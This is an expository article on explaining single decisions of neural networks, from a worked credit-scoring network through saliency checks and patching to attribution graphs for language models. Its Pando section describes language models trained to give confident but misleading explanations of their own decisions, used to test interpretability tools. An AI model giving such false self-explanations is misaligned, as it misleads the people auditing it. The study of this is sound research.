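# Explaining individual decisions of deep neural networks: weights, data and surrogate models

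## What it means to explain one decision

Explaining an individual decision of a deep neural network means saying why the network produced this output for this one input. A deep neural network is a mathematical function that turns a list of input numbers into an output through many steps of multiplying, adding and applying a simple cut-off. Such networks now score loan applications, read medical scans and write text. Explaining their decisions is part of a field called explainable AI, which goes back at least to the expert systems of the 1970s. One of these, MYCIN, a research program for diagnosing blood infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had led to a diagnosis. A neural network has no such rules. Its behaviour comes from numbers that an automatic procedure adjusted on examples, so anyone who wants reasons, including an applicant with a legal right to them, has to get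 them another way.

A record is a single input that the network makes a decision about, such as a loan application or a scan. A record-level explanation, which many authors call "local", explains the network's output for one record. A global explanation describes how the network behaves over all its inputs.

### From record to output

Networks consist of units, also called neurons. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, write a unit as σ(w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + b). The unit multiplies each incoming number x by a weight w, adds up the products and a constant b (the bias), and applies a fixed function σ to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*,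 describe the bias as a threshold that the weighted evidence has to pass. Training sets both weights and biases, and from here on "weights" covers both.

Units stand in layers. The input layer holds the record, each hidden layer takes its numbers from the layer before it, and the output layer delivers the result. A deep network has several hidden layers. A very small credit-scoring network with only one is enough to show the arithmetic:

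score = 1 + 2·max(0, income − debt) − max(0, debt − 1)

Income and debt are both in tens of thousands, and the bank approves an application that scores 0 or above. The network has two inputs, income and debt, two ReLU units and one output, with nine weights and biases in total. The first ReLU unit, the surplus unit, has weight 1 on income, weight −1 on debt and a bias of 0, so its activation is the applicant's surplus of income over debt. The second, the debt unit, has weight 0 on income, weight 1 on debt and a bias of −1, so it measures debt beyond 10,000. The output has weight 2 on the surplus unit, weight −1 on the debt unit and a bias of 1.

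An applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 4 applies. The computation runs as follows:

- Surplus unit: 1·3 − 1·4 + 0 = −1, which the ReLU replaces with 0.
- Debt unit: 0·3 + 1·4 − 1 = 3, which the ReLU leaves at 3.
- Output: 2·0 − 1·3 + 1 = −2.

The score is below 0 and the bank refuses.

The gradient is the list of rates at which a result changes when each number it depends on changes slightly. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights. In Petersen and Zech's account, a loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired outputs on a set of training examples, and an algorithm moves the weights step by step in the direction that reduces the loss. Explanation methods often use the gradient with respect to the record instead. For the refused applicant, it is 0 for income and −1 for debt, so a small increase in income does not change the score, while a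 small reduction in debt raises it by the same amount.

### Why the arithmetic is not enough

In one sense, the three lines of arithmetic fully explain the refusal, since anyone with the nine weights and the record can repeat them and get −2. The same holds for large networks if the additions run in the same order. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues sent one prompt 1,000 times to a large open language model, Qwen3-235B, at a setting that always picks the most probable next word fragment, and got 80 different replies. All the replies were identical for the first 102 fragments, then 992 placed Richard Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The server processed varying numbers of requests together, which changed the order of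 the sums. Once the team fixed that order, all 1,000 replies matched. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) obtained bit-for-bit agreement even between processors and graphics chips from different makers, for a language model with 1.61 billion weights.

A printout of that model's arithmetic would run to more than a billion multiplications per word fragment. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, accept such a printout as an explanation, but add that for all but trivial problems it is neither understandable nor efficient enough to be useful. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, noted that a few screens of code define an image classifier and its makers can inspect every weight after training, yet they knew nobody who could say how it tells a cat from a dog. They attributed this to a lack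 of compressibility. Three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found a comparably short account of Go, and the image classifiers of the time could not readily be shrunk below about 100,000 weights. They allowed that someone might one day find a readable intermediate description. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, also sees a need for one, because researchers can trace a network's computation exactly, but people cannot comprehend billions of low-level steps unless someone groups them into larger units that people recognise.

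Size is only part of the difficulty. The credit network is small enough to read in full, but its arithmetic may still not be what the refused applicant is asking for. An applicant who asks why the loan was refused may want to know which entries on the form the score depended on, or why a colleague got the loan when they did not. An applicant who accepts both answers may still want to know how the bank came to use a network that treats debt this way. Each question needs different information.

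### What the output depended on

The dependence question concerns one record and one fixed network. Someone with white-box access, the ability to read weights, activations and gradients, can answer it directly. So can someone with black-box access, the ability only to submit inputs and see outputs, though this takes more work. An outsider who submits the refused application with an income of 3.1 gets a score of −2 again, and with a debt of 3.9 gets −1.9. These two queries recover the gradient. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that such probing takes at least one run per input feature, while computing the gradient takes one or a few passes through the network regardless of the number of features. The result is usually a feature attribution, a list that gives each input feature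 a share of the responsibility for the output.

With white-box access, we can ask the same question about the network's internal components. Zhang and colleagues call the result component attribution. For the refused applicant, the surplus unit contributed 0, the debt unit −3 and the final bias +1.

Even here, whether income mattered to the refusal depends on the size of the change considered. The gradient for income is 0, so a small change in income would not affect the score. But a raise of 20,000 would bring the applicant's income to 5 and the score to 1 + 2 − 3 = 0, enough to get the loan. The rule for all applicants, that income above the level of debt counts double, has no effect on someone whose debt exceeds their income until the gap closes.

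### Why this applicant and not another

When a reporter asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he is said to have answered that that was where the money was. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, use the story to show that a why-question implies an alternative. Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the reporter had asked why he robbed at all. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of social science research, reports that people explain an event relative to another event that did not occur. Researchers call the event that occurred the fact and the alternative the foil.

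According to the philosopher Peter Lipton, quoted in Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), a good answer must cite a cause of the fact and the absence of a corresponding event in the history of the foil. This makes explanations much shorter. In an example from *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021), a company hires a job candidate. The candidate's application is one cause of the hiring, but it would also be a cause of a decision not to hire, so an answer to "why hire rather than not hire?" can leave it out.

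The choice of foil can also change the answer completely. Suppose the refused applicant, A, has two colleagues who got their loans:

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Surplus unit | Debt unit | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 | −2 | refuse |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | approve |
| C | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | approve |

B and C have the same score. Compared with B, A was refused because of debt, since their incomes are equal. Compared with C, A was refused because of income. Both reasons are correct, and the weights don't determine which one A should be given, because none of the nine numbers records what other applicants earn or owe. That information has to come from a reference population, which is the set of records, or the single baseline record, that the explained record is compared with. Lenders face this choice in practice. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026),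 in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, note that the official commentary on the US credit rules gives two example benchmarks: the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the average of all applicants. If the first group resembles B and the second resembles C, the same refusal gets two different principal reasons.

When someone asks "why" without stating a foil, the listener has to infer it. To study how people do this, Besch and Gerstenberg gave about 200 participants, in four groups, the same 15 short scenarios. One group picked the contrast that the person asking "why" had in mind. The others judged what was likely to happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead. The chosen contrasts correlated most strongly with judgments of what could have happened (0.82), followed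 by closeness (0.62) and prior expectation (0.58). The scenarios concerned everyday matters such as opening a window, so the result may not carry over to credit decisions. Software that receives a typed "why?" must also infer the foil, and Besch and Gerstenberg ran four language models through the same task. The models' most common choice matched the human one in 12 of 15 scenarios for Llama-3.1-70B, in 10 for GPT-5.2 and in only 5 for the small Qwen2.5-7B.

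Miller describes a rival view on which some why-questions have no foil. People ask them out of curiosity about the fact itself, and the answer is an unbroken causal chain rather than a difference. On that view, the dependence question could be asked without a foil. In practice, it is hard to separate from a comparison, because testing what the score would be "without" the debt means replacing the debt with some other number, and choosing that number sets the comparison.

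### Why training produced this network

Suppose the bank got its nine numbers by training the network on past loans. An applicant who asks why the network deducts a full point for every 10,000 of debt is asking about those loans, and the finished weights are a poor guide to them. Petersen and Zech observe that different weights, and even different architectures, typically give the same function. In the credit network, doubling the weights into the surplus unit and halving the weight that leaves it changes three numbers but no scores. Different data can also leave the weights the same. If the formula already fits two files of past loans perfectly, training on either file would not change the weights, however much the files differ.

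Answering the training question therefore takes the training data, and often more. The most direct test is to remove one loan, retrain the network and see how A's score changes. Zhang and colleagues describe repeating this for every example in a large dataset as prohibitively slow. In *ExPLAIND*, Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026) proved an exact alternative for networks trained with AdamW, a widely used training algorithm. The final output equals the output of the untrained network, minus a contribution from each training example at each training step, minus a term for AdamW's routine shrinking of the weights. Computing those contributions takes the data and the weights at every intermediate step.

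Sheh and Monteath distinguish explanations of how a model used a record's attributes from explanations that also cover how training produced the model. They find that the second kind has been largely forgotten. In their example, a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A map of the pixels that mattered helps its operators, but they would also want to know what in the training led to the mistake, because that may help them predict where else the system will make it.

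The questions outsiders can ask therefore depend on what a developer has released. Donaghy and colleagues sort language models into tiers. Outsiders can only query a closed model, so they can ask only the black-box form of the dependence question. An open-weight model such as Qwen or DeepSeek adds white-box access, but its training data remain wholly or partly hidden. Open-source models such as OLMo and Pythia come with their data and training recipe. Donaghy and colleagues add a fully auditable tier, in which anyone can replay a training step and check the result exactly. For their own model, they released the full pretraining dataset and a checkpoint every 100 steps. None of these tiers includes a reference population. For example, a bank could publish its network and training code and still keep its current applicants' files private, as it probably should.

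### Fidelity and faithfulness

Authors often use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" interchangeably to describe how good an explanation is. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review, defines fidelity as how well an explanation approximates the model's predictions. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) defines it as agreement with the mechanisms behind the prediction, and treats faithfulness as a synonym. An explanation can have one of these properties without the other, so it helps to have a word for each. Fidelity is how closely the outputs of a surrogate model, a simpler model fitted to imitate the network, match the network's outputs. Faithfulness is whether an explanation identifies what the network's computation actually depended on.

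Suppose every applicant's monthly repayment is exactly one hundredth of their debt. A surrogate that takes income and repayment as its inputs can then reproduce every score, so its fidelity is perfect. An explanation that attributes A's score to repayments is still unfaithful, because the network does not take repayment as an input. If A renegotiated the loan to halve the monthly repayment but still owed 40,000, the score would stay at −2.

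Fidelity is easy to measure, since it only requires comparing two sets of outputs. Faithfulness is harder, and Shanklin and colleagues show that its established measures conflict. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score for the decision falls when the inputs cited in an explanation are removed. Sufficiency measures how well the score holds up when only those inputs are kept. Infidelity compares the changes that an attribution predicts with the changes that occur. Any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Some researchers have concluded from such conflicts that faithfulness may not be a sensible design goal, at least for networks that process graphs. Shanklin and colleagues conclude only that the general requirement is incomplete until someone specifies how the explanation should be interpreted. "Debt was the reason" can mean that the score would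 have been different with a different debt, which is true of A. It can also mean that a debt of 40,000 is enough by itself to cause a refusal, which is false, as C's approval shows.

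## Tracing one output through the weights

With the credit network's nine weights and applicant A's form, one can examine what the score depended on without looking at past loans. The methods differ in how far they depart from the form A filled in. The gradient covers only tiny changes, while counterfactual search makes changes as large as needed to reach a different decision. They give different answers about whether income mattered in A's refusal.

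### The gradient and a unit that is off

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, write the gradient explanation as ∂S/∂x, where S is the model's output and x the record. Software computes it backwards from the output, multiplying the weights and slopes along each path. A ReLU has slope 1 when its unit is on and slope 0 when its unit is off. For A, the paths are:

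- Debt through the debt unit: −1 × 1 × 1 = −1.
- Debt through the surplus unit: 2 × 0 × (−1) = 0.
- Income through the surplus unit: 2 × 0 × 1 = 0.

Income has weight 0 on the debt unit, so that path adds nothing. A owes more than A earns, which keeps the surplus unit off, and its slope of 0 cancels everything behind it, including the largest weight in the network. That is why A's gradient is 0 for income, even though a large enough raise would get A the loan:

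| Change to A's form | Surplus unit | Debt unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Income from 3 to 4 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Income from 3 to 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Debt from 4 to 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Debt from 4 to 2.67 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0 |

The gradient is consistent with the effect of the raise because the score stays at −2 only until income reaches 4, the level of A's debt. Above that, the surplus unit switches on and each further unit of income adds 2 points. Each unit of debt that A pays off adds 1 point until debt falls to 3, the level of A's income, and 3 points after that. Extrapolating the gradient would therefore suggest that A cut debt by 2, when a cut of 1.33 is enough.

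A ReLU network follows one linear formula wherever the same units stay on. Around A, that formula is score = 2 − debt. The gradient gives its slopes exactly but doesn't show where the formula stops applying. For A's income, that point is 10,000 away. In a network with many thousands of units, some unit will usually switch after a much smaller change.

### Passing relevance back layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides up the score instead of measuring its slope. It first assigns the whole score to the output as "relevance". It then divides each unit's relevance among that unit's inputs, in proportion to what each contributed to the unit's sum, and repeats this until it reaches the input record.

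For A, the score is first divided among the surplus unit (0), the debt unit (−3) and the final bias (+1). The debt unit's −3 is then divided in proportion to the terms of its own sum, 4 − 1 = 3. Debt supplied 4/3 of that sum and the unit's bias −1/3, so debt receives −4 and the bias +1. Income receives 0. Debt's −4 and the two biases' combined +2 add up to the score of −2.

In a ReLU network, this basic rule always gives each input a share equal to its value times its gradient, so income again gets a share of 0 while the surplus unit is switched off. The shares can also jump. If A's income rose from 3.9 to 4.1, the score would move only from −2 to −1.8, but income's share would go from 0 to +8.2 and debt's from −4 to −12. Practitioners use variants of the rule that dampen such jumps, for example by adding a small constant to the sum that a unit divides by. The method is still used for language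 models, for example by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) in *Circuits Updates*, who use it in the backward passes of a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers.

Relevance propagation has an implicit comparison record. Oh (2025), in *A method for explaining individual predictions in neural networks*, carries contributions forward through the layers instead of backward, using only the weights and the record, and states that the baseline is zero. Oh's test network predicted a price of $29,060 for a house in the Boston area. Its number of rooms contributed +$71,670 and the local pupil–teacher ratio −$24,980. The share of residents whom the dataset classes as lower status, 7.53%, contributed −$8,560. SHAP, which measures contributions from the average prediction, gave the same share a contribution of +$2,140. Both signs make sense, because the share lowers the predicted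 price compared with a district that has no such residents and raises it compared with a typical one. However, a buyer who saw only one of these contributions would draw the wrong conclusion about the other comparison.

### Maps from networks that have learned nothing

For an image, the gradient gives one number per pixel, usually shown as a heat map called a saliency map. These maps often outline the object in the picture, but that doesn't prove they are right. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random numbers, block by block from the output down. At each stage they recomputed the maps for 200 images and measured how well the ranking of pixels matched the original ranking.

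Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, produced the same maps however much of the network the team randomised. The plain gradient changed most. The team conjectured that the maps mostly reflect low-level features such as edges, which even an untrained network of this design picks up. A longer paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, soon replaced this one and responded to objections from two of the inventors of integrated gradients, another method in the test.

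A map that stays the same after everything the network learned is erased can't be evidence of what it learned. A map that changes with the weights passes this check but can still be wrong. The problem also extends beyond the methods of 2018. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists reports of plausible explanations for random networks from feature attribution, probes (small classifiers that read internal activations), sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis found brain regions in a dead salmon that appeared to respond to human emotions. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against explicit alternatives.

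A stricter test needs a network whose reasons are known in advance. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) built 14 such networks by setting every weight by hand, so that each detects one chemical pattern in a molecule. The networks made no errors on millions of molecules, so any wrong explanation comes from the explanation method. For one pattern, the gradient and the gradient times the input both returned empty explanations, although the pattern alone decided the output. This is the same failure as with A's income.

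The team also built two versions of each network, with different final steps that give the same decisions. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, ranked the pattern's atoms first in every test molecule for 11 of the 14 patterns with one final step, but for only 1 with the other. Two networks that agree on every decision can therefore get different explanations because their final steps are written differently. Matuszek and colleagues caution that they constructed these networks deliberately and that trained ones may not fail as often.

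### Swapping in values from another run

Activation patching tests the network's internal parts directly. The experimenter runs the network on two records, copies one internal value from the second run into the first, and lets the computation continue. If the output moves towards the second record's output, the copied value accounts for part of the difference between the two outputs.

Applicants B (income 3, debt 2) and C (income 6, debt 4) can both serve as donors for A:

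| Value copied into A's run | A's new score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus unit from C (2) | 2 | approve |
| Debt unit from C (3) | −2 | refuse |
| Surplus unit from B (1) | 0 | approve |
| Debt unit from B (1) | 0 | approve |

With C as the donor, the surplus unit accounts for the whole difference, which is consistent with C and A having the same debt. With B as the donor, patching either unit alone reverses the refusal. Patching also finds the surplus unit that the gradient missed, because it moves the unit to a value that another applicant produced. Patching requires a second record, and choosing that record again means choosing a foil. In larger networks, a patched run can also combine internal values that no real record would produce together, and its output is then weak evidence about any real decision.

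### Searching for a different decision

Counterfactual search looks for a changed record that gets a different decision, usually the closest one. It is the only one of these methods whose result an applicant can act on without knowing anything about the network. The search needs a measure of distance, and the answer depends on it. All of the following changes bring A's score to exactly 0:

- Debt alone falls by 13,300. This is the smallest change if one simply adds up the amounts.
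- Income rises by 6,200 and debt falls by 9,200. This is the smallest change in straight-line distance.
- Income alone rises by 20,000.

A simple search algorithm repeatedly takes small steps in the direction of the gradient. Starting from A, it first changes only debt, because the gradient for income is 0. When debt drops below 3, the surplus unit switches on and the search starts to raise income too. It stops at an income of about 3.15 and a debt of 2.77, a valid counterfactual but not the closest one by either measure. If the search could change only income, it would never leave A, which might lead to the wrong conclusion that no income would be enough. With images, the closest counterfactual is often a scatter of pixel changes too faint to see, which reverses the decision without explaining it.

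### Regions where the decision cannot change

Logic-based methods address the opposite question by proving how far the record can change without affecting the decision. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik et al., 2025) defines a space explanation of a class as a logical formula such that the network assigns that class to every input satisfying it. Sampling can't guarantee this, because an untested input between any two tested ones may get a different result.

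For the credit network, we can find such regions by hand. One method widens the range of one feature at a time as far as the decision allows. Starting with income, it finds that the bank refuses everyone with a debt of at least 4 and an income below 5. Starting with debt, it finds that the bank refuses everyone with an income of at most 3 and a debt above 2.67. Both rules always hold, and neither region contains the other. Labbaf and colleagues criticise earlier methods because their results depend on the order of the features in this way and because they cannot express relations between features. One such relation completely describes the bank's refusals, which occur when debt is above 2 and three times the debt exceeds twice the income plus 2.

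Their method finds such relations automatically. It translates the network into a logical formula and adds the condition that the output belongs to a different class from the record's. It then fixes the inputs to the record's values and passes everything to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula or proves that none exist. Since the network assigns the record to its class, the solver proves that no such values exist. Craig interpolation then extracts the explanation from that proof, as a weaker condition on the inputs that is still enough to rule out a different class.

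On a network with 13 medical inputs and 50 hidden units that classifies heart attack risk, the method took one solver call and 0.04 seconds per patient. Widening each feature separately took about 40 calls and 0.53 seconds. The fast method's explanations averaged 51 inequalities, more than most patients would want to read. Removing every unnecessary inequality cut this to about 4 but raised the time to 17 seconds. On the two larger networks, this removal did not finish within the two-hour limit for a dataset. On the largest network, which classified handwritten digits and had 784 inputs and 200 hidden units, an explanation of 209 inequalities took about 10 seconds per image. These networks are tiny compared with a language model of a billion weights, so for now the guarantee is realistic mainly for small networks that use data from forms and tables, such as credit models.

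Such a guarantee covers only what the network outputs, not which internal steps produce that output. Researchers who study language models have mostly tried to identify those steps.

### Attribution graphs for language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or word fragments. Attention layers move information from one token position to another. The layers between them, called multilayer perceptrons or MLPs, consist of units like those in the credit network and process the information at each position. Tracing an answer through these individual units, or neurons, is difficult because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, therefore uses a trained substitute for the MLP layers. The substitute consists of millions of new units, called features, which imitate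 the outputs of the MLP layers under a penalty that keeps most features at zero for any given token. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital" or the state of Texas.

The resulting replacement model imitates the original imperfectly. The largest version built for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active per token on average. When it replaced all the MLP layers, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. To leave out trivial cases, the team had picked prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still gives a figure of about 50% for complete replacement.

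To explain one output, the team builds a local replacement model for one prompt:

1. At every layer and token position, it adds an error term equal to the difference between the original's output and the imitation's.
2. It freezes the attention patterns, which determine how strongly each position draws on each other position, at their values in the original run.
3. It freezes the scaling factors that the model uses to keep its activations in range.

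*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the local model then matches the original exactly only on the given input, because the error terms are specific to that input. The exact match is not evidence of a good explanation. Even the formula "score = 0" becomes exact for applicant A if we add an error term of −2. The quality of the explanation depends on how much of the output passes through features that people can interpret and how much comes from the error terms.

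Freezing makes the links between features linear. The weight of a link is the first feature's activation times its fixed influence on the second, and a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming links. The attribution graph consists of these features and links, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the candidate outputs. Even for a short prompt, it can have millions of links. An algorithm prunes the graph to about a tenth of its nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%, and researchers then group similar features by hand.

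Reading the weights between features once for all prompts can be misleading. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that features that are never active together can still have large weights between them, which suggest a connection that the model never uses. The activations recorded for a prompt show which weights the model used on that prompt.

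#### Checking a graph by intervention

Because the graph describes a substitute, it offers only hypotheses about the original. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. It also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

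The team tested the two-step route by intervening in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features from a run on a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is activation patching applied to features instead of single units, and it is strong evidence that the model used a representation of the state to reach the answer.

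The intervention technique used by Lindsey and colleagues holds activations fixed in the layers it changes, which guarantees that some effects on other features match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer, though these do not always fit a simple account. The graph for 36 + 59 contained features for the final digits 6 and 9. Suppressing the features for 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9, with the correct tens digit. Suppressing the features for 9 made it answer 91, rather than the 92 expected if it had added 6 to 6.

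Across many features, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between a graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another and the measured effect of removing the first. They also perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way. The effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew with each further layer.

#### How often a graph gives a usable account

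Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One limitation of the original graph is that it freezes attention, so it leaves out why the model attended to a particular token. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" token but doesn't explain why the model attended to it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each of the two positions. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the paper shows that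 certain attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, attend more to positions where a "correct answer" feature is active. When the team moved that feature to a wrong option, the model's answer changed to match. However, this method breaks the computation up at every layer, and the steps through the MLP layers are no longer linear, so an explanation may hold only very close to the given prompt.

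*Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) retrains the model to use less than 0.5% of its attention links. Models with up to 7 billion weights kept their performance on ordinary text, and the traced mechanisms involved up to four times fewer attention heads. The explanation applies to the retrained model, so it helps users only if the developer deploys that model.

Error terms can also dominate a graph. In one case, the model refused a request, written in scrambled capitals, for password-stealing software. Nearly all nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the team could not trace the refusal back to those words.

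Graphs show only active features, but sometimes an output occurs because a feature was off. Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. Explaining a made-up answer about a person requires knowing why those features were off, but the graph has no node for them. A graph of A's refusal would likewise leave out the surplus unit, which a higher income would have switched on.

Since 2025, the method has spread and researchers have questioned its main component. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made it available for open-weight models, and Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, hosts replications by researchers from five organisations. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends it to a model that takes images as well as text. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), a new way of allocating active features raised the replacement score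 from 0.577 to 0.617 over 100 prompts. This score measures how much of the path from prompt to output runs through features rather than error terms, so more than a third still runs through error terms.

Two publications from October 2026 raise the question of whether the second model is necessary. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that many of the trained features are essentially the network's own neurons, and that replacements built from neurons distorted the model's output less than trained features did. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that neurons in modern networks can be understood as they are. A preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles", meaning a neuron's positive or negative side, have one main job. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*,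 collected reactions from interpretability researchers that ranged from euphoria to indifference, and warned against comparing the 90% directly with an earlier figure of 1.7%. If Cammarata is right, researchers could trace outputs through the original network without error terms, but the attention problem would remain.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term goal of decomposing models completely and towards work likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months.

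### Several mechanisms for one output

Better tools might not settle which mechanism produced an output. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited evidence would leave only one possible answer. Méloux and colleagues argue that common questions in interpretability may not meet this condition, and that this helps explain the field's false discoveries and findings that don't carry over to new cases.

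The patching experiment on A is a small example. We know all nine weights in the credit network, yet there are two answers to which unit was responsible for A's refusal as opposed to B's approval, the surplus unit and the debt unit, because swapping either one reverses the decision. The network's arithmetic is unique but supports more than one short explanation. One can report both units or add a rule for choosing between them, which has to come from outside the network.

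The same thing happens with language models. Ameisen and colleagues gave their research model the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to …" and built two graphs. When features could write only to their own layer, the graph contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. When features could write to all later layers, the chain shrank to a few features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, and graphs of this type have higher replacement scores. But only the longer one shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer. The team concedes that the shorter graph is unfaithful to the original model if this reinforcement does happen there.

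## Does seeing the weights help?

Weights and architecture together determine a network's output for every input. Atkinson (2024) starts from this fact in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* and asks why researchers don't simply train a model to turn weights into interpretations. But an outsider who could submit every possible record would learn the same function without seeing any weights. The credit network follows one linear formula in each of four regions, which depend on which of its two ReLU units are on. Someone who knows roughly where the regions lie can recover all four formulas from twelve queries, three per region.

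Real outsiders rarely know that much. Suppose a programmer at the bank adds three units that together contribute 200·[max(0, debt − 7.3) − 2·max(0, debt − 7.35) + max(0, debt − 7.4)]. They raise the scores of applicants who owe between 73,000 and 74,000 by up to 10 points and leave all other scores unchanged. An outsider who tries 100 random debts between 0 and 100,000 has a 37% chance of missing that range. Someone who reads the weights can see the three units, which have biases of −7.3, −7.35 and −7.4.

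Even unlimited queries don't show how a network computes its scores. This formula gives every applicant the same score as the original one:

score = 1 + 2·income − 2·debt + 2·max(0, debt − income) − max(0, debt − 1)

This version gives applicant A a score of 1 + 6 − 8 + 2 − 3 = −2. The +2 comes from a unit that measures how far income falls below debt. The original instead has a surplus unit, which contributes 0. The gradient depends only on the function, so it is the same in both versions. Outsiders can recover the gradient with queries, but not the contributions of the units.

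### Ten queries and a planted rule

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured what white-box tools add when queries are scarce. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, to make yes-or-no decisions based on records with ten named fields, such as whether to buy a certain car. Each copy learned its own randomly chosen decision tree, a series of tests on one to four of the fields, so the team knew the true rule in every case.

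Language models can also explain themselves in words, and a truthful explanation might make the tools unnecessary. The team therefore trained a third of the models to give the true reason after each answer, a third to give a confident reason based on unrelated fields, and a third to give only the answer.

For each model, GPT-5.1, a much stronger language model, was given ten records with the model's decisions and wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to the other 90 records. In some runs, GPT-5.1 was also given the model's own explanations or the output of one white-box tool for the same ten records. These tools included relevance patching, which is related to layer-wise relevance propagation; the logit lens, which treats a middle layer as if it were the last one; and a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into parts that people may be able to name. The last column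 of the table covers only models without explanations. It gives an F1 score, which measures how well the fields in the written rule match those in the true rule and penalises both missing and superfluous fields.

| Added to the ten records | Accuracy, no explanation (%) | Accuracy, true explanation (%) | Accuracy, misleading explanation (%) | Fields, F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
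| Model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| Attribution graph | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |

Asking the model for an explanation worked better than any tool when the explanation was truthful, but worse than using the ten answers alone when it wasn't. Only the two gradient-based tools helped in all three groups, by about 3 to 6 points. The advantage of relevance patching was about 10 points when GPT-5.1 saw only three records and had no truthful explanation. With ten records and no explanation, it was about 6 points for rules with two or three fields and just under 4 for rules with four. On the four-field rules, relevance patching still found many more of the right fields, but knowing the fields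 doesn't reveal the thresholds at which the decision changes, and every method reached only about 57–61% accuracy.

Zhong and colleagues also tried a program that used neither weights nor a language model. It assumed that the rule was a decision tree and took a vote among the trees that fitted the ten answers. Its accuracy was 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three groups, about the same as with the gradient. Knowing what kind of rule to look for therefore helped about as much as this form of access to the weights.

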